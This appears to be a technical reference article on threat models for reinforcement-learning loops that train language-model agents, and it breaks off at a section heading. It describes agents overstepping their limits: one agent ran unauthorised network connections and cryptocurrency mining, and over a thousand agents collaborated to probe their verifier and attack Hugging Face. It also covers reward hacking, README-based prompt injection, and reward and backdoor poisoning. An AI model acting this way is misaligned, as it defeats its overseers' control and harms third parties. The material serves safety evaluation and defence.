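# Formal threat models for modular reinforcement-learning loops with language-model components, and their use in safety evaluation

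## What are the parts of the loop, and what does a threat model say about them?

In reinforcement learning, a system learns from the consequences of its actions. Developers now use it to train AI agents, which are language models that write code, search the web or operate software over many steps. Many of these agents consist of separate parts, such as a planner that divides up the work and a verifier that marks the result, and several of the parts may be language models. When the agent's experience is used to train at least one part, the whole system is a modular loop. A threat model, a term from computer security, states who might interfere with a system, how they might do it, and what would count as harm. A modular loop is harder to write a threat model for than an ordinary program, because text passed between parts can carry instructions as well as information, and what happens in one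 task can change how the agent behaves in later ones.

### Reinforcement learning in brief

The textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (Bista, 2026) starts from a cycle in which an agent observes the state of its environment (the current situation), takes an action, and receives a numerical reward and the next state. The agent picks actions using a rule called its policy, usually written π(a | s), the probability of action a in state s. An episode is one complete run, such as a game or a single task.

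The agent learns to maximise its return, the sum of rewards with later rewards counting for less: G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, where γ lies between 0 and 1. In Bista's example, a drone that relays phone signals gets the most immediate reward by hovering over a crowd, but when its battery is low, it gets a higher return by leaving to recharge. Bista also warns that a badly designed reward can produce behaviour that is mathematically optimal but wrong in practice. This is usually called reward hacking, which means getting high reward without doing the intended task.

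When the policy is a language model, the visible part of the state is the text in the model's context, which is all the text it processes before generating its output. An action is a stretch of generated text, often containing a tool command. The model learns through updates to its parameters, the numbers that determine its output. *LEGO-RL* (Du, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical update for coding agents. The system makes several attempts at the same task, gives each a reward of 0 or 1, subtracts the group's average and divides by the group's spread. Training then makes the above-average attempts more likely and the below-average ones less likely. If all attempts get the same reward, the model learns nothing from the group. The arithmetic also gives a lone pass among many failures the largest weight in its group, even if the pass was undeserved.

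### The four parts that a modular design adds

*In-the-Flow Agentic System Optimization for Effective Planning and Tool Use* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes AgentFlow, a system that answers questions with the help of search and code. At each turn a planner reads the question, the list of tools and the memory so far, then chooses a sub-goal and a tool. An executor runs the tool. A verifier outputs 0 to continue or 1 to stop, and a fixed function adds the turn to memory. All the modules start as copies of the same small language model, but training changes only the planner's copy. At the end a separate language-model judge compares the final answer with the correct one, and every planning decision in the episode receives the same reward of 0 or 1.

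In AgentFlow, the planner and the trained policy are one model, while other designs keep them separate. A threat model has to identify parts by what they do, because the same name can refer to different functions. AgentFlow's verifier determines when to stop, while the verifier in *StructAgent* (2026), a design for long computer tasks, determines what the system may write into its stored state.

A simulator replaces something the agent would otherwise interact with in the world. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey, separates simulators of systems, which produce web pages or terminal output, from simulators of people, who are less predictable and often don't say what they want. Phan, Huynh and colleagues (2026) built a simulator of people in *MIMESIS*. They trained a language model on human conversations to write as a user would, froze it, and then trained agents by having them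 talk to it. The choice of simulator affects how hard the task is. The same agent succeeded in 63.6% of conversations with real users, and in 82.4 to 84.4% when leading commercial models played the user.

For coding, the verifier is usually a program. Du and colleagues define a task as a problem statement, a repository (a project's store of code) and an executable verifier, which inspects the final state of the repository and returns 0 or 1. *One to More, More to One* (Zhao, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) specifies that to earn a 1, the agent's change must apply cleanly, pass tests that the broken code failed, and not break tests that already passed. In their setup, the agent may see the problem, the repository and the output of its tools, but not the reference solution or the hidden test results. The code runs on an isolated machine called a sandbox, and Du and colleagues write that the learning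 signal is "only as trustworthy as the sandbox and the verifier".

Memory is already in commercial use. GitHub (2026) describes a system in which its Copilot coding agents store facts about a repository, each with a citation to the lines of code that support it. An agent reviewing code might record that a version number appears in three files and must match in all of them. In a later session, the agent's prompt includes recent facts and an instruction to check their citations before relying on the facts. According to GitHub's documentation, the system deletes a fact that goes unused for 28 days.

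### A coding agent as the running example

The example from here on is an imaginary agent. A user of an accounting program asks it to fix the monthly export, which leaves out the last day of each month. The planner breaks the request into steps: reproduce the fault, find the function responsible, correct it, and add a test. The policy, a language model with a file editor and a command line, carries out each step in a copy of the repository. During training, a simulator plays the user, answering questions and objecting when the work goes wrong. Once the planner marks the task as finished, the verifier runs tests that the policy has not seen and gives a reward of 1 or 0. Memory stores short lessons for later tasks, for instance that this project stores all its dates in one time zone.

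*SWE-WhatIf* (Kim, Wu and Kim, 2026) describes a close counterpart to the simulated user. The system takes a recorded session between a developer and a coding agent and extracts what the developer wanted, what would satisfy each wish, and what prompted it. It can then reply to a different agent as that developer might. For example, it objects to a premature commit (saving a change to the project's history too early) only if the new agent makes one. Kim and colleagues use the simulator to evaluate agents. The running example also uses a simulated user for training, as Phan and colleagues do.

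This example shows the agent's channels. The planner receives the user's request and passes the current step to the policy, which reports its progress back. The policy sends edits and commands to the repository and gets back file contents, test output and error messages. Some of that text comes from strangers, because a project includes other people's libraries and documentation. The policy and the simulator exchange messages. Memory supplies lessons to the planner and the policy at the start of an episode and receives a new lesson from the policy at the end. The verifier reads the finished repository, and its reward goes into the training record without passing through the policy. The policy has no direct channel to the verifier, but it has an indirect one because it writes the files that the verifier reads.

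*Qwen-Planner-Agent* (2026), which describes a phone assistant from Alibaba, gives a formula that helps check whether such a list is complete. The policy's context at each step is c = H(x, m, K, o, a), where x is the user's request, m the retrieved memory, K the loaded skills (stored instructions for using tools), o the past observations and a the past actions. H is the harness, the ordinary software that assembles these into one text. Each input to H is a channel into the policy, and an adversary who can write to any of them can add text to the model's context. The verifier has its own inputs, including records of the environment that the policy need not see.

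### What happens in an episode and what happens in an update

During an episode, the policy's parameters stay fixed while the repository changes, the conversation grows, and memory may gain an entry. The update comes afterwards, when training software uses the records and rewards of many episodes to change the parameters. The phone assistant's parameters also stay fixed while it serves users. Its developers validate and number each new version offline, and people review ambiguous and release-critical decisions.

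The boundary between episodes and updates is not always clear. Du and colleagues run the two at the same time, so the policy that produced an episode may be an older version than the one learning from it. They also found that a harness may shorten or rewrite the conversation between turns, so they record the model's exact output as it is generated instead of reconstructing it later. They give zero weight to episodes that crashed for technical reasons. Each of these steps determines what the update learns from, so each counts as a channel.

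A lesson stored in memory during one episode can alter the next without any update to the model's parameters. A malicious line in a library's documentation could therefore cause harm within a single task, affect later tasks as a stored lesson, or influence the parameters through an episode that earned a reward. An operator can delete a bad lesson, but undoing a bad update generally requires restoring an earlier version of the model.

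### The six fields of a threat model

For a loop like this one, a threat model needs six fields. The failure condition is the event that counts as a failure. The adversary is whoever or whatever brings it about. Access lists what the adversary can read and write on each channel. Timing is when the adversary may act: before training, during an episode, between episodes or during an update. The budget limits how much it may do, in attempts, words, corrupted records or computing power. The trusted parts are those the evaluator assumes are intact.

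The fields in this list come from published threat models, but the arrangement is this reference's own and no standard prescribes it. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, sorts attacks under five headings: type of system, stage of the life cycle, the attacker's goals, the attacker's capabilities and access, and the attacker's knowledge. The six-field version here treats knowledge as read access. It also adds budget, because without it a defence that fails on every second attempt looks the same as one that fails once in ten thousand. The taxonomy leaves out flaws that cause failures without any attacker, but a threat model for a loop that learns must include them because reward hacking can occur this way.

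Computer security has long called the trusted parts of a system its "trusted computing base". *SoK* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026), a survey of attacks on agents, includes in that base the model's weights and system prompt, the sandbox, the store of passwords and the indexing of private documents. It excludes the model's output, which has to be checked before anything runs. This division suits an agent whose weights never change. In a modular loop, earlier episodes partly determine the weights, so an evaluator who trusts the weights has to specify which update they come from.

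Listing access by channel follows *Toward a Safe Internet of Agents* (Wibowo and Polyzos, 2026), which treats each component of an agent as an interface that adds both capability and exposure, and every memory store as a trust boundary. The paper excludes the poisoning of model weights, so its scheme fits the episode better than the update. Copilot's memory shows why permissions alone are not enough. Copilot's agents record facts about a repository only in response to actions by people with permission to change it. This rule limits who can start the session but not who wrote the text the agent reads during it, and a threat model has to cover both.

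### What "formal" adds

A formal threat model must define the failure condition and the adversary's permitted moves precisely enough that two evaluators working separately would test the same thing, but it need not contain a theorem. "The agent resists manipulation" is too vague. One evaluator might argue with the agent in the chat window, another might hide commands in a library's documentation, and both could report that the agent passed. The table shows one way to make the claim precise for the running example, using six fields and illustrative numbers. The situation comes from Dehghantanha and Homayoun, who describe a coding assistant that clones a project whose README file contains instructions to download and run a malicious program.

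| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Failure condition | The policy runs a program downloaded from an address outside an approved list |
| Adversary | An outsider who maintains one library that the project uses |
| Access | Writes that library's README file; reads only public information about the agent |
| Timing | Finishes writing before the episode starts; no updates between attempts |
| Budget | 20 versions of the text, each at most 500 words, with 10 episodes per version |
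| Trusted parts | Planner, simulator, verifier, memory (empty at the start), sandbox, and the policy's weights as of a named version |

A program can check this failure condition against the log of commands, so nobody has to judge whether the agent seemed manipulated. The attack success rate here is the share of the 200 episodes in which the forbidden event occurs. If two evaluators still disagree, they can at least find the field in which their tests differ.

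Precise fields also show which other adversaries a result covers. Suppose a second adversary can do everything the first can and can also write to memory. Its best attack is at least as good as the first adversary's best, because it can use any attack the first can. A finding of safety against the stronger adversary therefore covers the weaker one, but not the reverse. This reasoning applies to the best possible attack, which a finite test may fail to find.

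When a threat model is precise, a developer can tune a defence to the listed moves, but real attackers can use others. Leaving the fields vague only makes this problem harder to see. GitHub tested Copilot's memory by planting false facts whose citations pointed to irrelevant or nonexistent code, and reports that its agents consistently caught and corrected them. The write channel and the planted content are clear from GitHub's account, but the number of attempts is missing, and the test did not include a false fact with a convincing citation.

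## Who or what counts as the adversary?

The threat model for the accounting agent includes one adversary, an outsider who maintains a library. A modular loop can also fail because of a malicious user, a supplier of data or models, a customer who sets the reward on a rented training service, or the trained policy itself. The human and organisational adversaries differ mainly in which channels they can write to. The policy is harder to classify because it may exploit a flaw without anyone directing it, and published definitions differ on whether that counts as an attack.

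### Five sources of failure

An outsider writes content that the agent reads, such as a web page, a bug report or a README file. The outsider has no right to give the agent orders, so obeying any of them is a failure. A malicious user does have that right, so the failure condition has to list what the agent should refuse, such as a request from a user of the accounting program for code that sends a fraction of every payment to a private account. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, calls this misuse, meaning that the user deliberately directs the system to cause harm against the developer's intent.

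A supplier acts before reinforcement learning starts. *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors* (Lai, Carlini and colleagues, 2026) studies a supplier who slips examples into the data used for an earlier stage of training. This supplier can't change the later training data, the reward or the training software, but runs a server that the agent can reach during training and afterwards. That condition is easy to overlook in a threat model, but it means the sandbox's network rules help determine how much access the supplier has.

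Some companies offer reinforcement learning as a service. *Token Buncher* (2025) lists OpenAI, Amazon Bedrock and Thinking Machines' Tinker. In the arrangement that *Bait* (Huang, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) describes, the customer chooses the tasks and scores the responses, while the provider's machines generate the responses and update the model. A harmful reward can undo a model's safety training, and a customer might supply one on purpose or by accident. The customer has the same access in both cases, so intent mostly affects how much effort the customer puts in, since a deliberate attacker can study the provider's defence and try again.

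The trained policy can hack its reward without outside help. The accounting policy might learn to write code that handles only the months the hidden tests are likely to check, leaving the export broken for the rest of the year. It would need only the write access it already has for the real job. Nobody has to plan this, because the training updates reinforce whatever code passes the tests.

### Two incidents with no known outside attacker

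*Let It Flow* (2025) reports that ROME, a coding agent built by a team at Alibaba, opened an unauthorised connection to an outside machine during training and used some of the processors meant for training to mine cryptocurrency. The agent had not been prompted to do either, and its tasks did not require it. When the company's cloud firewall first flagged a burst of violations from the training servers, the team suspected a badly configured network or an intruder. The violations recurred at irregular intervals over several runs, and the team compared the firewall's timestamps with the training records. The traffic matched episodes in which the agent was calling tools and running code.

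The team calls these acts "instrumental side effects" of tool use under reinforcement learning. A contributor to *The first confirmed instance of an LLM going rogue*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, noted that "instrumental" can mean many things, such as a step towards some goal or just a by-product of using tools. The team does not report how many episodes there were or whether they earned higher rewards than others, so it is unclear whether training strengthened the behaviour or the agent did it by chance.

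A larger incident occurred in July 2026 while OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must break into software through one specified weakness. The main independent account is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated from one another, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and sent more than 70,000 messages and files in five days. Roughly 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* attributes the incident primarily to an internal research prototype that the company did not intend to release. METR estimates that this model accounted for about 95% of the agents involved. The others were instances of GPT-5.6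 Sol, which OpenAI had already released.

ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30 to 40% of its targets can't be broken into in the specified way. Agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to fool the verifier. METR used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation, to sort the recorded reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour, allowing several motives for each. It found that 97 wanted information about the verifier or access to it, and 89 wanted solutions or records of other attempts. About 60 mainly wanted to find out how the verifier worked. Agents often recognised that the attack was outside their task, and one reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." These figures are provisional, because a model under investigation did the sorting and METR did not check it in detail.

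The agents also wrongly expected the verifier to read the record of their work and reject any answer they had obtained by cheating. They spent much of their effort trying to defeat this check, which OpenAI had not implemented. An evaluator could not have predicted this from a list of what the policy can read, and so should also ask what the policy is likely to believe about how it will be graded.

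### Three ways to draw the line

*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*, published by the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA in October 2026, sets out ten voluntary practices for developers of highly capable agents. It defines a control incident as an event in which an agent takes "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures. "Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor any adversary directed the action. If an agent acts on a prompt injection, or because someone deliberately planted a backdoor in the model, the agencies treat the action as instructed and do not count it as the primary cause of a control incident. They distinguish control incidents, which have an AI system as their source, from cybersecurity incidents, which have a system or information as their target. One event can be both, as at Hugging Face.

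This definition suits a test with no hostile input. The evaluator gives the agent ordinary tasks, some of them impossible, and counts breaches of the operator's rules. The definition is harder to apply after a real event, because investigators first have to rule out a hidden instruction, as the ROME team had to do before it could stop looking for an intruder.

Another common division separates safety, which covers harm arising from the model's own inabilities, from security, which covers harm caused by a malicious actor other than the model. An evaluator can test the two separately by running a task first with every input intact and then with an adversary who may alter some of them. Failures in the first run are safety problems, and any additional failures in the second are security problems. But the agents in both incidents showed considerable skill at things nobody wanted, so "inability"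 describes neither incident well. Because the division assumes the attacker is someone other than the model, it also offers no obvious way to describe a policy that searches for weaknesses in its verifier.

Shah and colleagues sort risks by which actor, if any, has bad intent. In misuse, the adversary is the user. In misalignment, it is the AI system, which knowingly causes harm that the developer did not intend. Mistakes have no adversary, and structural risks come from the interaction of many people, organisations or systems. This scheme helps identify defences. For misalignment, Shah and colleagues borrow from computer security and treat the AI as an untrusted insider, with limited access and constant monitoring. The scheme is weaker as a basis for testing, because they use "knowingly" so broadly that it covers even an "instinctive" bias acquired in training, and an evaluator can't tell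 from a log of commands whether a system acted knowingly in that sense.

The table applies all three divisions to the accounting agent. The agencies classify injection and backdoors explicitly, and the other entries extend each definition to a new case.

| Case | NIST, NSA and CISA: control incident? | Safety or security? | Shah and colleagues: risk area |
|---|---|---|---|
| A README file orders the agent to run a program | No | Security | No exact match |
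| The user asks for code that steals payments | No | Security | Misuse |
| A supplier plants a backdoor | No | Security | No exact match |
| A customer sets a harmful reward by accident | Yes, if the resulting act is significant and breaks the operator's rules | Safety | Misalignment or mistake |
| The policy learns to satisfy the tests without fixing the export | Yes, on the same conditions | Safety | Misalignment if knowing, otherwise mistake |

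Some failures need two causes. Suppose training has taught the accounting policy to run any script described as making failing tests pass, because doing so has often raised its reward. An outsider then adds a line to a README recommending such a script. An agent without the learned habit would have ignored the line. Under the agencies' definition, running the script is probably an instructed action, so it would not be counted as a control incident, even though the habit remains and another text could trigger it. The supplier that Lai and colleagues study poses a similar problem, because the behaviour it plants is almost absent until reinforcement learning with clean data and an unaltered reward makes it common.

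An evaluator can separate the causes by testing the model before and after reinforcement learning, each time with and without the injected line. Suppose the trained model fails in 40% of episodes with the line and 1% without it, while the earlier model fails in 2% with the line and never without it. Training alone adds 1 percentage point and the line alone adds 2, so the other 37 come from the combination. To cover such cases, a threat model should name the outsider as the adversary and remove the policy's weights from the list of trusted parts.

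METR notes that agents in the Hugging Face incident may have taken requests from other agents as instructions. Of the 100 agents in its sample, 25 gave a direct assignment or a division of labour as a reason for joining. Another agent is not the operator, but it is also unclear whether it counts as an "adversarial source". If it does, an attack that no person ordered could consist largely of instructed actions. Applying the definition to the group of agents as a whole seems more sensible, since nobody outside it directed the attack.

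### Should the policy be modelled as a worst-case adversary?

A worst-case model assumes that the policy will do whatever causes the most harm within its permitted access. If Π is the set of possible policies, and F(π) is the probability that policy π causes the failure, the evaluator looks for the maximum of F(π) over Π. A bound on that maximum holds for any policy that training might produce. The main argument for using a worst-case model is that the evaluator therefore doesn't need to decide whether the policy has intentions.

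Optimisation is another reason to expect behaviour that resembles an attack. *No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of verifiers for robots, explains that training against a score pushes a policy towards inputs that the verifier scores wrongly, because the score is highest there. *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026) used an artificial adversary to stand in for this pressure. At each of 250 steps, the adversary proposed 16 changes to a program and kept the one that scored highest. With a sound verifier, the programs improved and the true reward rose to 0.869. With a learned verifier that stayed fixed, the adversary reached the highest available score within about 15 steps, but the true reward stuck at 0.178. Assuming an adversary therefore exposed the fault in the learned verifier without doing harm when the verifier was sound.

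The objection is that a worst-case bound may be too loose to guide a test. If even one wrong edit passes the accounting program's hidden tests, some policy in Π always submits that edit, and the worst-case probability of failure is 1. Real training starts from a particular model and can reach only some of the policies in Π, so it might never find the edit, but the worst-case probability is the same as if training would find it in an hour.

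Evidence from verifiers suggests that the choice of adversary matters a great deal. Gupta and Joshi (2026) surveyed 58 studies in *Checking the Checkers* and concluded that random errors mostly slow learning, while the damaging errors are those a policy can trigger often enough for training to reinforce the behavior. In one of the experiments they review, Egashira and colleagues used a verifier that wrongly accepted arithmetic answers containing the word "python". Training drove accuracy down to 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a correct verifier. When a fault of this kind worked only half the time, the policy did not exploit it. The survey also shows that testing against a dedicated attacker can overstate the danger. Strings found by deliberate search made language-model judges accept wrong answers more than 90% of the time in 22 of 24 judge-dataset combinations, but more realistic strings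 succeeded at most 58% of the time.

The agents at OpenAI were not worst-case adversaries either. METR describes one that considered emailing a dataset's owner to ask for access but dropped the idea after another agent objected that this would be social engineering. Others gave up their own chance of passing to collect information for the group, which doesn't fit the simpler assumption that a policy maximises its own reward. But an evaluator who modelled each agent separately would have underestimated what 1,200 of them could do together.

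*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) offers an alternative to assuming the worst case. It trained models against seven kinds of faulty verifier, in a setting small enough (124,416 possible situations) for a program to calculate the correct reward exactly. An audit of the verifier's errors and a short trial run showing how often the reward reached its maximum predicted which kind of failure full training would produce. Most software projects have no exact reward to audit against, so it is unclear how well the method would work for the accounting agent.

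Replacing the worst case with a simulated attack has its own risk, because the simulation may miss exploits that the policy discovers in training. Gupta and Joshi mention a learned verifier that withstood attacks based on its internal gradients but that a policy still exploited during training. Worst-case reasoning still makes sense for hard boundaries, such as whether the policy can write to the verifier's files, where a single breach would be serious and a program can check the rule. For estimating how often a failure will occur, a better model is an adversary with the same starting weights and number of attempts as the real training run.

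That number belongs in the budget field. If the policy finds an exploit with probability p in each attempt, and attempts are independent, the chance of finding it at least once in N attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ. Suppose the accounting agent trains for 500 updates, each using 64 tasks with 8 attempts per task, for a total of 256,000 attempts. An exploit with a p of 1 in 100,000 then has about a 92% chance of being found, while one with a p of 1 in 100 million has about a 0.3% chance. These figures cover only discovery, and a single success may not be enough for the policy to learn to repeat the exploit. But p can also rise during the run if training rewards attempts that come close to the exploit, so the evaluator has to estimate it again from later versions of the policy.

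## What do adversarial decision-process models offer?

An evaluator must specify the task and the changes an adversary can make to it before looking for the worst policy or attack. Adversarial decision processes provide a way to do this by adding an adversary to the standard mathematical model of reinforcement learning. Evaluators can solve small problems exactly with these models, and some of the solutions show surprising ways an agent under attack should behave. Researchers developed most of the models for robots and video games, whose states are lists of numbers, and several results weaken or fail when the state is text.

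### The process without an adversary

*Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) defines a Markov decision process as a tuple (S, A, r, P, p₀), where S is the set of states, A is the set of actions, and p₀ is the distribution of the first state. Taking action a in state s leads to state s′ with probability P(s, a, s′), and that transition earns the reward r(s, a, s′). R(π, P) is the average return of policy π, with γ again discounting later rewards.

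"Markov" means that the current state and action fix the probabilities of the next state, so earlier history adds no information. An agent in such a process needs neither memory nor randomness, because some policy that always takes the same action in the same state does at least as well as any other, wherever the process starts.

The accounting agent can't see the whole state, which includes the hidden tests. A partially observable process covers this case by adding a set of observations X and a function O(x | s), which gives the probability of seeing x in state s.

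### Where an adversary can act

*Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* (Schott, Delas and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes between perturbing and altering. An adversary perturbs one item in one step, such as a single observation. The ability to do so alters a component of the process, because it changes how observations correspond to states. The table shows how the distinction applies to the accounting agent.

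| Element | Perturbation of one step | Component altered |
|---|---|---|
| Observation | A line of test output changes before the policy reads it | Observation function O |
| Action | A different command runs from the one the policy issued | Transition function P |
| Transition | A file in the repository changes while the command runs | Transition function P |
| Reward | A verdict of 0 becomes 1 | Reward function r |

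A false observation affects the rest of the episode only if it changes the policy's actions, so an evaluator can detect a successful observation attack by comparing actions with and without it. To detect an attack that changes a file, the evaluator has to inspect the repository itself, because the change affects everything afterwards even if the policy's actions stay the same. Schott and colleagues leave reward attacks out of their survey because an agent uses rewards only in training, but a threat model for a loop that keeps training has to include them.

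The usual model for attacks on transitions is a robust Markov decision process. The designer chooses a policy π to maximise the return, while the adversary chooses transition probabilities P from an uncertainty set U to minimise it: max over π of min over P in U of R(π, P). Many algorithms assume that the adversary can choose separately for each state and action. This makes the problem tractable, but it also allows combinations of worst-case transitions that could never occur together.

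The size of the uncertainty set U also matters. Schott, Gherbi and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning*, show a small grid world in which a standard robust algorithm avoids the path to the goal when U is large. They instead restrict training to attacks that let a policy adapted to the attack recover a chosen fraction of the lost return. The same idea is useful in testing, because if an adversary can delete the accounting program's repository, every agent fails and the result doesn't show which agent is safer.

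### An adversary who controls what the agent sees

Prompt injection acts mainly through observations, and the closest classical model comes from Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*. Their state-adversarial process is the tuple (S, A, B, R, p, γ), where R is the reward, p the transition probability and B the new element. In each step:

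1. The environment is in the true state s.
2. The adversary shows the agent a state ν(s), which must belong to the perturbation set B(s).
3. The policy picks an action from π(a | ν(s)), based on the state it was shown.
4. The environment moves on from the true state s, using p(s′ | s, a).

An ordinary partially observable process can't represent this, because its observation errors have fixed probabilities, while the adversary here picks the worst error for the policy it faces. The value of a fixed policy under the strongest adversary satisfies

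V(s) = min over ŝ in B(s) of Σₐ π(a | ŝ) Σₛ′ p(s′ | s, a) [R(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)].

The policy term contains the shown state ŝ, while the transition term contains the true state s. Zhang and colleagues prove that finding the best adversary for a fixed policy amounts to solving an ordinary Markov decision process, in which the adversary's action is the state it shows. A best adversary therefore exists and needs no randomness. This supports the common practice of training an adversary by reinforcement learning against a frozen agent, although training may not find the best adversary.

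Finding the best policy is harder. Zhang and colleagues give an example with three states and two actions, where one action gives a reward of 1 in the first state and the other gives a reward of 1 in the remaining two. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, the best ordinary policy gets a discounted return of 100 from any starting state. An adversary who can show any state in place of any other reduces this to 0 by making the policy choose wrongly every time. Choosing at random gets an expected return of 50 from every starting state, whatever the adversary does. Always taking the second action gets 100 from two of the states but 0 from the first. Randomness can therefore help, and no policy that depends only on the current observation is best from every starting state.

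Zhang and colleagues left open whether remembering past observations would solve the problem. Kaplowitz, Bohnet Zurcher and colleagues (2026), in *Epsilon-Nash Equilibria in History-Dependent SA-MDPs*, prove that it does not always. Memory can raise an agent's return by exposing patterns in the false observations, but in some processes no policy, even one with full memory, is best from every starting state. A best policy does exist for a given distribution of starting states, and their algorithm approximates it. So far it has handled small games and the Atari game Freeway, looking 12 steps ahead. A claim that an agent is "optimally robust" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the mix of tasks from which episodes start.

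Zhang and colleagues also bound the loss from the strongest adversary. It is at most α times the largest change in the policy's action probabilities that any permitted false state can cause. They measure this change by total variation distance, which runs from 0 (no change) to 1 (completely different actions). The constant is α = 2[1 + γ/(1 − γ)²] × max|R|. With γ = 0.99 and rewards between 0 and 1, α is 19,802, while the most an agent could lose is 100. The bound is therefore informative only if false observations shift the action probabilities by less than about half a percentage point. A policy might meet this condition for small sensor errors, but a coding agent is supposed to act on test reports, so a false report would probably shift its action probabilities by more.

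### A one-step example

Suppose the accounting agent has finished its fix and must decide whether to ship it. The code is sound with probability 0.8. Shipping earns +1 if the code is sound and −4 if it is faulty, and holding it back earns 0. The agent can't inspect the code directly but receives a report reading "sound" or "faulty".

If the report is accurate, an agent that trusts it ships only sound code and earns 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 on average. If an adversary flips the report, the same agent holds back all the sound code and ships all the faulty code, for an average of 0.2 × (−4) = −0.8. An agent that ignores the report averages 0, whether it always holds or always ships (0.8 − 0.8 = 0).

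A policy that relies partly on the report would not do better either. Let p be the probability of shipping after a "sound" report and q the probability after a "faulty" one. The agent earns 0.8(p − q) with an honest report and −0.8|p − q| against the adversary. Any use of the report that gains in the first case loses as much in the second, so the best worst-case policy ignores the report by setting p equal to q.

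The value depends heavily on B. A digital signature might stop an adversary from forging a "sound" report but not from replacing a genuine "sound" report with "faulty". The table compares the possibilities for an agent that always trusts the report.

| What the adversary can do | B(sound) | B(faulty) | Average reward | Episodes in which faulty code ships |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | {sound} | {faulty} | 0.8 | 0% |
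| Flip either report | {sound, faulty} | {sound, faulty} | −0.8 | 20% |
| Only turn "sound" into "faulty" | {sound, faulty} | {faulty} | 0 | 0% |
| Only turn "faulty" into "sound" | {sound} | {sound, faulty} | 0 | 20% |

The last two adversaries reduce the average reward equally, but only the second causes faulty code to be shipped. In a state-adversarial process, the adversary's objective is to minimise reward, whereas a threat model specifies a failure condition. An evaluator can match the objective to the threat model by giving the adversary a reward of 1 when the failure occurs and 0 otherwise.

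The worst case may also be too pessimistic for choosing a policy. Suppose the adversary controls the report in a fraction c of episodes, independently of whether the code is sound. Trusting the report is then worth 0.8(1 − 2c), which is better than ignoring it whenever c is below one half. But trusting it would also ship faulty code in a fraction 0.2c of episodes, which might be unacceptable for software that handles payments.

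### Rewards that are wrong without an attacker

The report in this example misleads the agent while it acts. A wrong reward misleads the training process, even without an adversary. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) models this with a corrupt reward process, which contains a true reward Ṙ(s) and a corruption function C. The agent observes R̂(s) = Cₛ(Ṙ(s)), but the designers care about Ṙ. In one of the paper's cases, a boat-racing agent earned a high observed reward by circling a lagoon and hitting the same targets, although it lost every race. Reward hacking observed in a coding agent has the same form, with R̂ = 1 and Ṙ = 0.

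Everitt and colleagues measure failure by regret, the true reward an agent loses compared with a policy that knows the truth. They prove that if any reward function and any corruption are possible, every policy's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst policy. The proof pairs each world with one in which good states are bad but the observed rewards are identical. The agent therefore behaves the same way in both worlds, and its true rewards in the two add up to 1 per step, so it can't do well in both.

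An agent can lose nearly all the available reward even when few states are corrupt. Everitt and colleagues construct a class of environments where at most two states have corrupt rewards, high-reward states are plentiful, and the agent can never get trapped. An agent that maximises observed reward can still lose 1 − 1/n per step in the long run, where n is the number of states that might be corrupt. With 100 such states, the loss is 0.99 out of a maximum of 1. An agent that treats the observed reward only as evidence about the true reward can do equally badly, because it cannot learn which states are corrupt.

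Observing a state's reward from other states does help. When at most q states are corrupt, the agent can learn every true reward if it can observe each one from a known safe state or from more than 2q different states. In the second case, most of the observations must be correct. With one corrupt state, observations from three states are enough. The result assumes that errors depend on where the observation is made. Three language-model judges that share a blind spot would all misjudge the same code, so their majority vote would offer no such guarantee.

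### When is it cheap to poison rewards?

Reward poisoning adds an attacker who changes rewards during training so that the agent learns a target policy π† of the attacker's choosing. *When Can You Poison Rewards?* (Aguilar Escamilla, Hong and colleagues, 2026) determines when small changes are enough in linear Markov decision processes, where a list of numbers φ(s, a) describes each state and action, and both rewards and transition probabilities are linear functions of that list. The attacker sees every step, and the size of the attack is the total absolute change in reward, Σ|r − r̂|. If the verifier gives one reward of 0 or 1 per episode, this total is the number of flipped verdicts.

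The authors call a process attackable if the attacker can make the agent follow π† in all but a vanishing share of T training episodes, at a total cost that grows more slowly than T. Their test looks for altered reward parameters that satisfy three conditions:

- In every state that π† visits, the target action has a higher long-run value than any other action by at least a margin ε.
- The rewards for the target actions stay the same.
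- The parameters stay within a fixed size limit.

An attack requires little intervention exactly when the largest achievable ε is greater than zero. The attacker then has to intervene only when the agent departs from π†, which an agent that learns well does less and less often. Finding the largest ε is a convex optimisation problem, so standard software can solve it for small processes.

A one-step case shows why some processes resist attack. Suppose the target action has the description ½v and its rival has v. Any linear reward then gives the rival exactly twice as much as the target. The attacker can't change the target's reward, which is positive, so no permitted change makes the target the better action. The relationship between the two descriptions provides this protection, so the agent needs no special defence.

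Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues tried the test on three simulated control tasks, using linear descriptions that a neural network had learned. Attacks achieved their goal 97 to 100% of the time where the test predicted vulnerability, and failed 88 to 93% of the time where it predicted robustness. But the same task could pass in one training run and fail in another because the learned description differed, and the guarantee may not extend to the original task. A robust result would give even less assurance for a language model, whose internal description of text changes as it trains. The work is more useful as a warning that an attack can do harm even if it corrupts only a few rewards. This also applies to poisoned simulators, because the owner of a simulator that supplies the reward can alter it.

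### Why distance does not work for text

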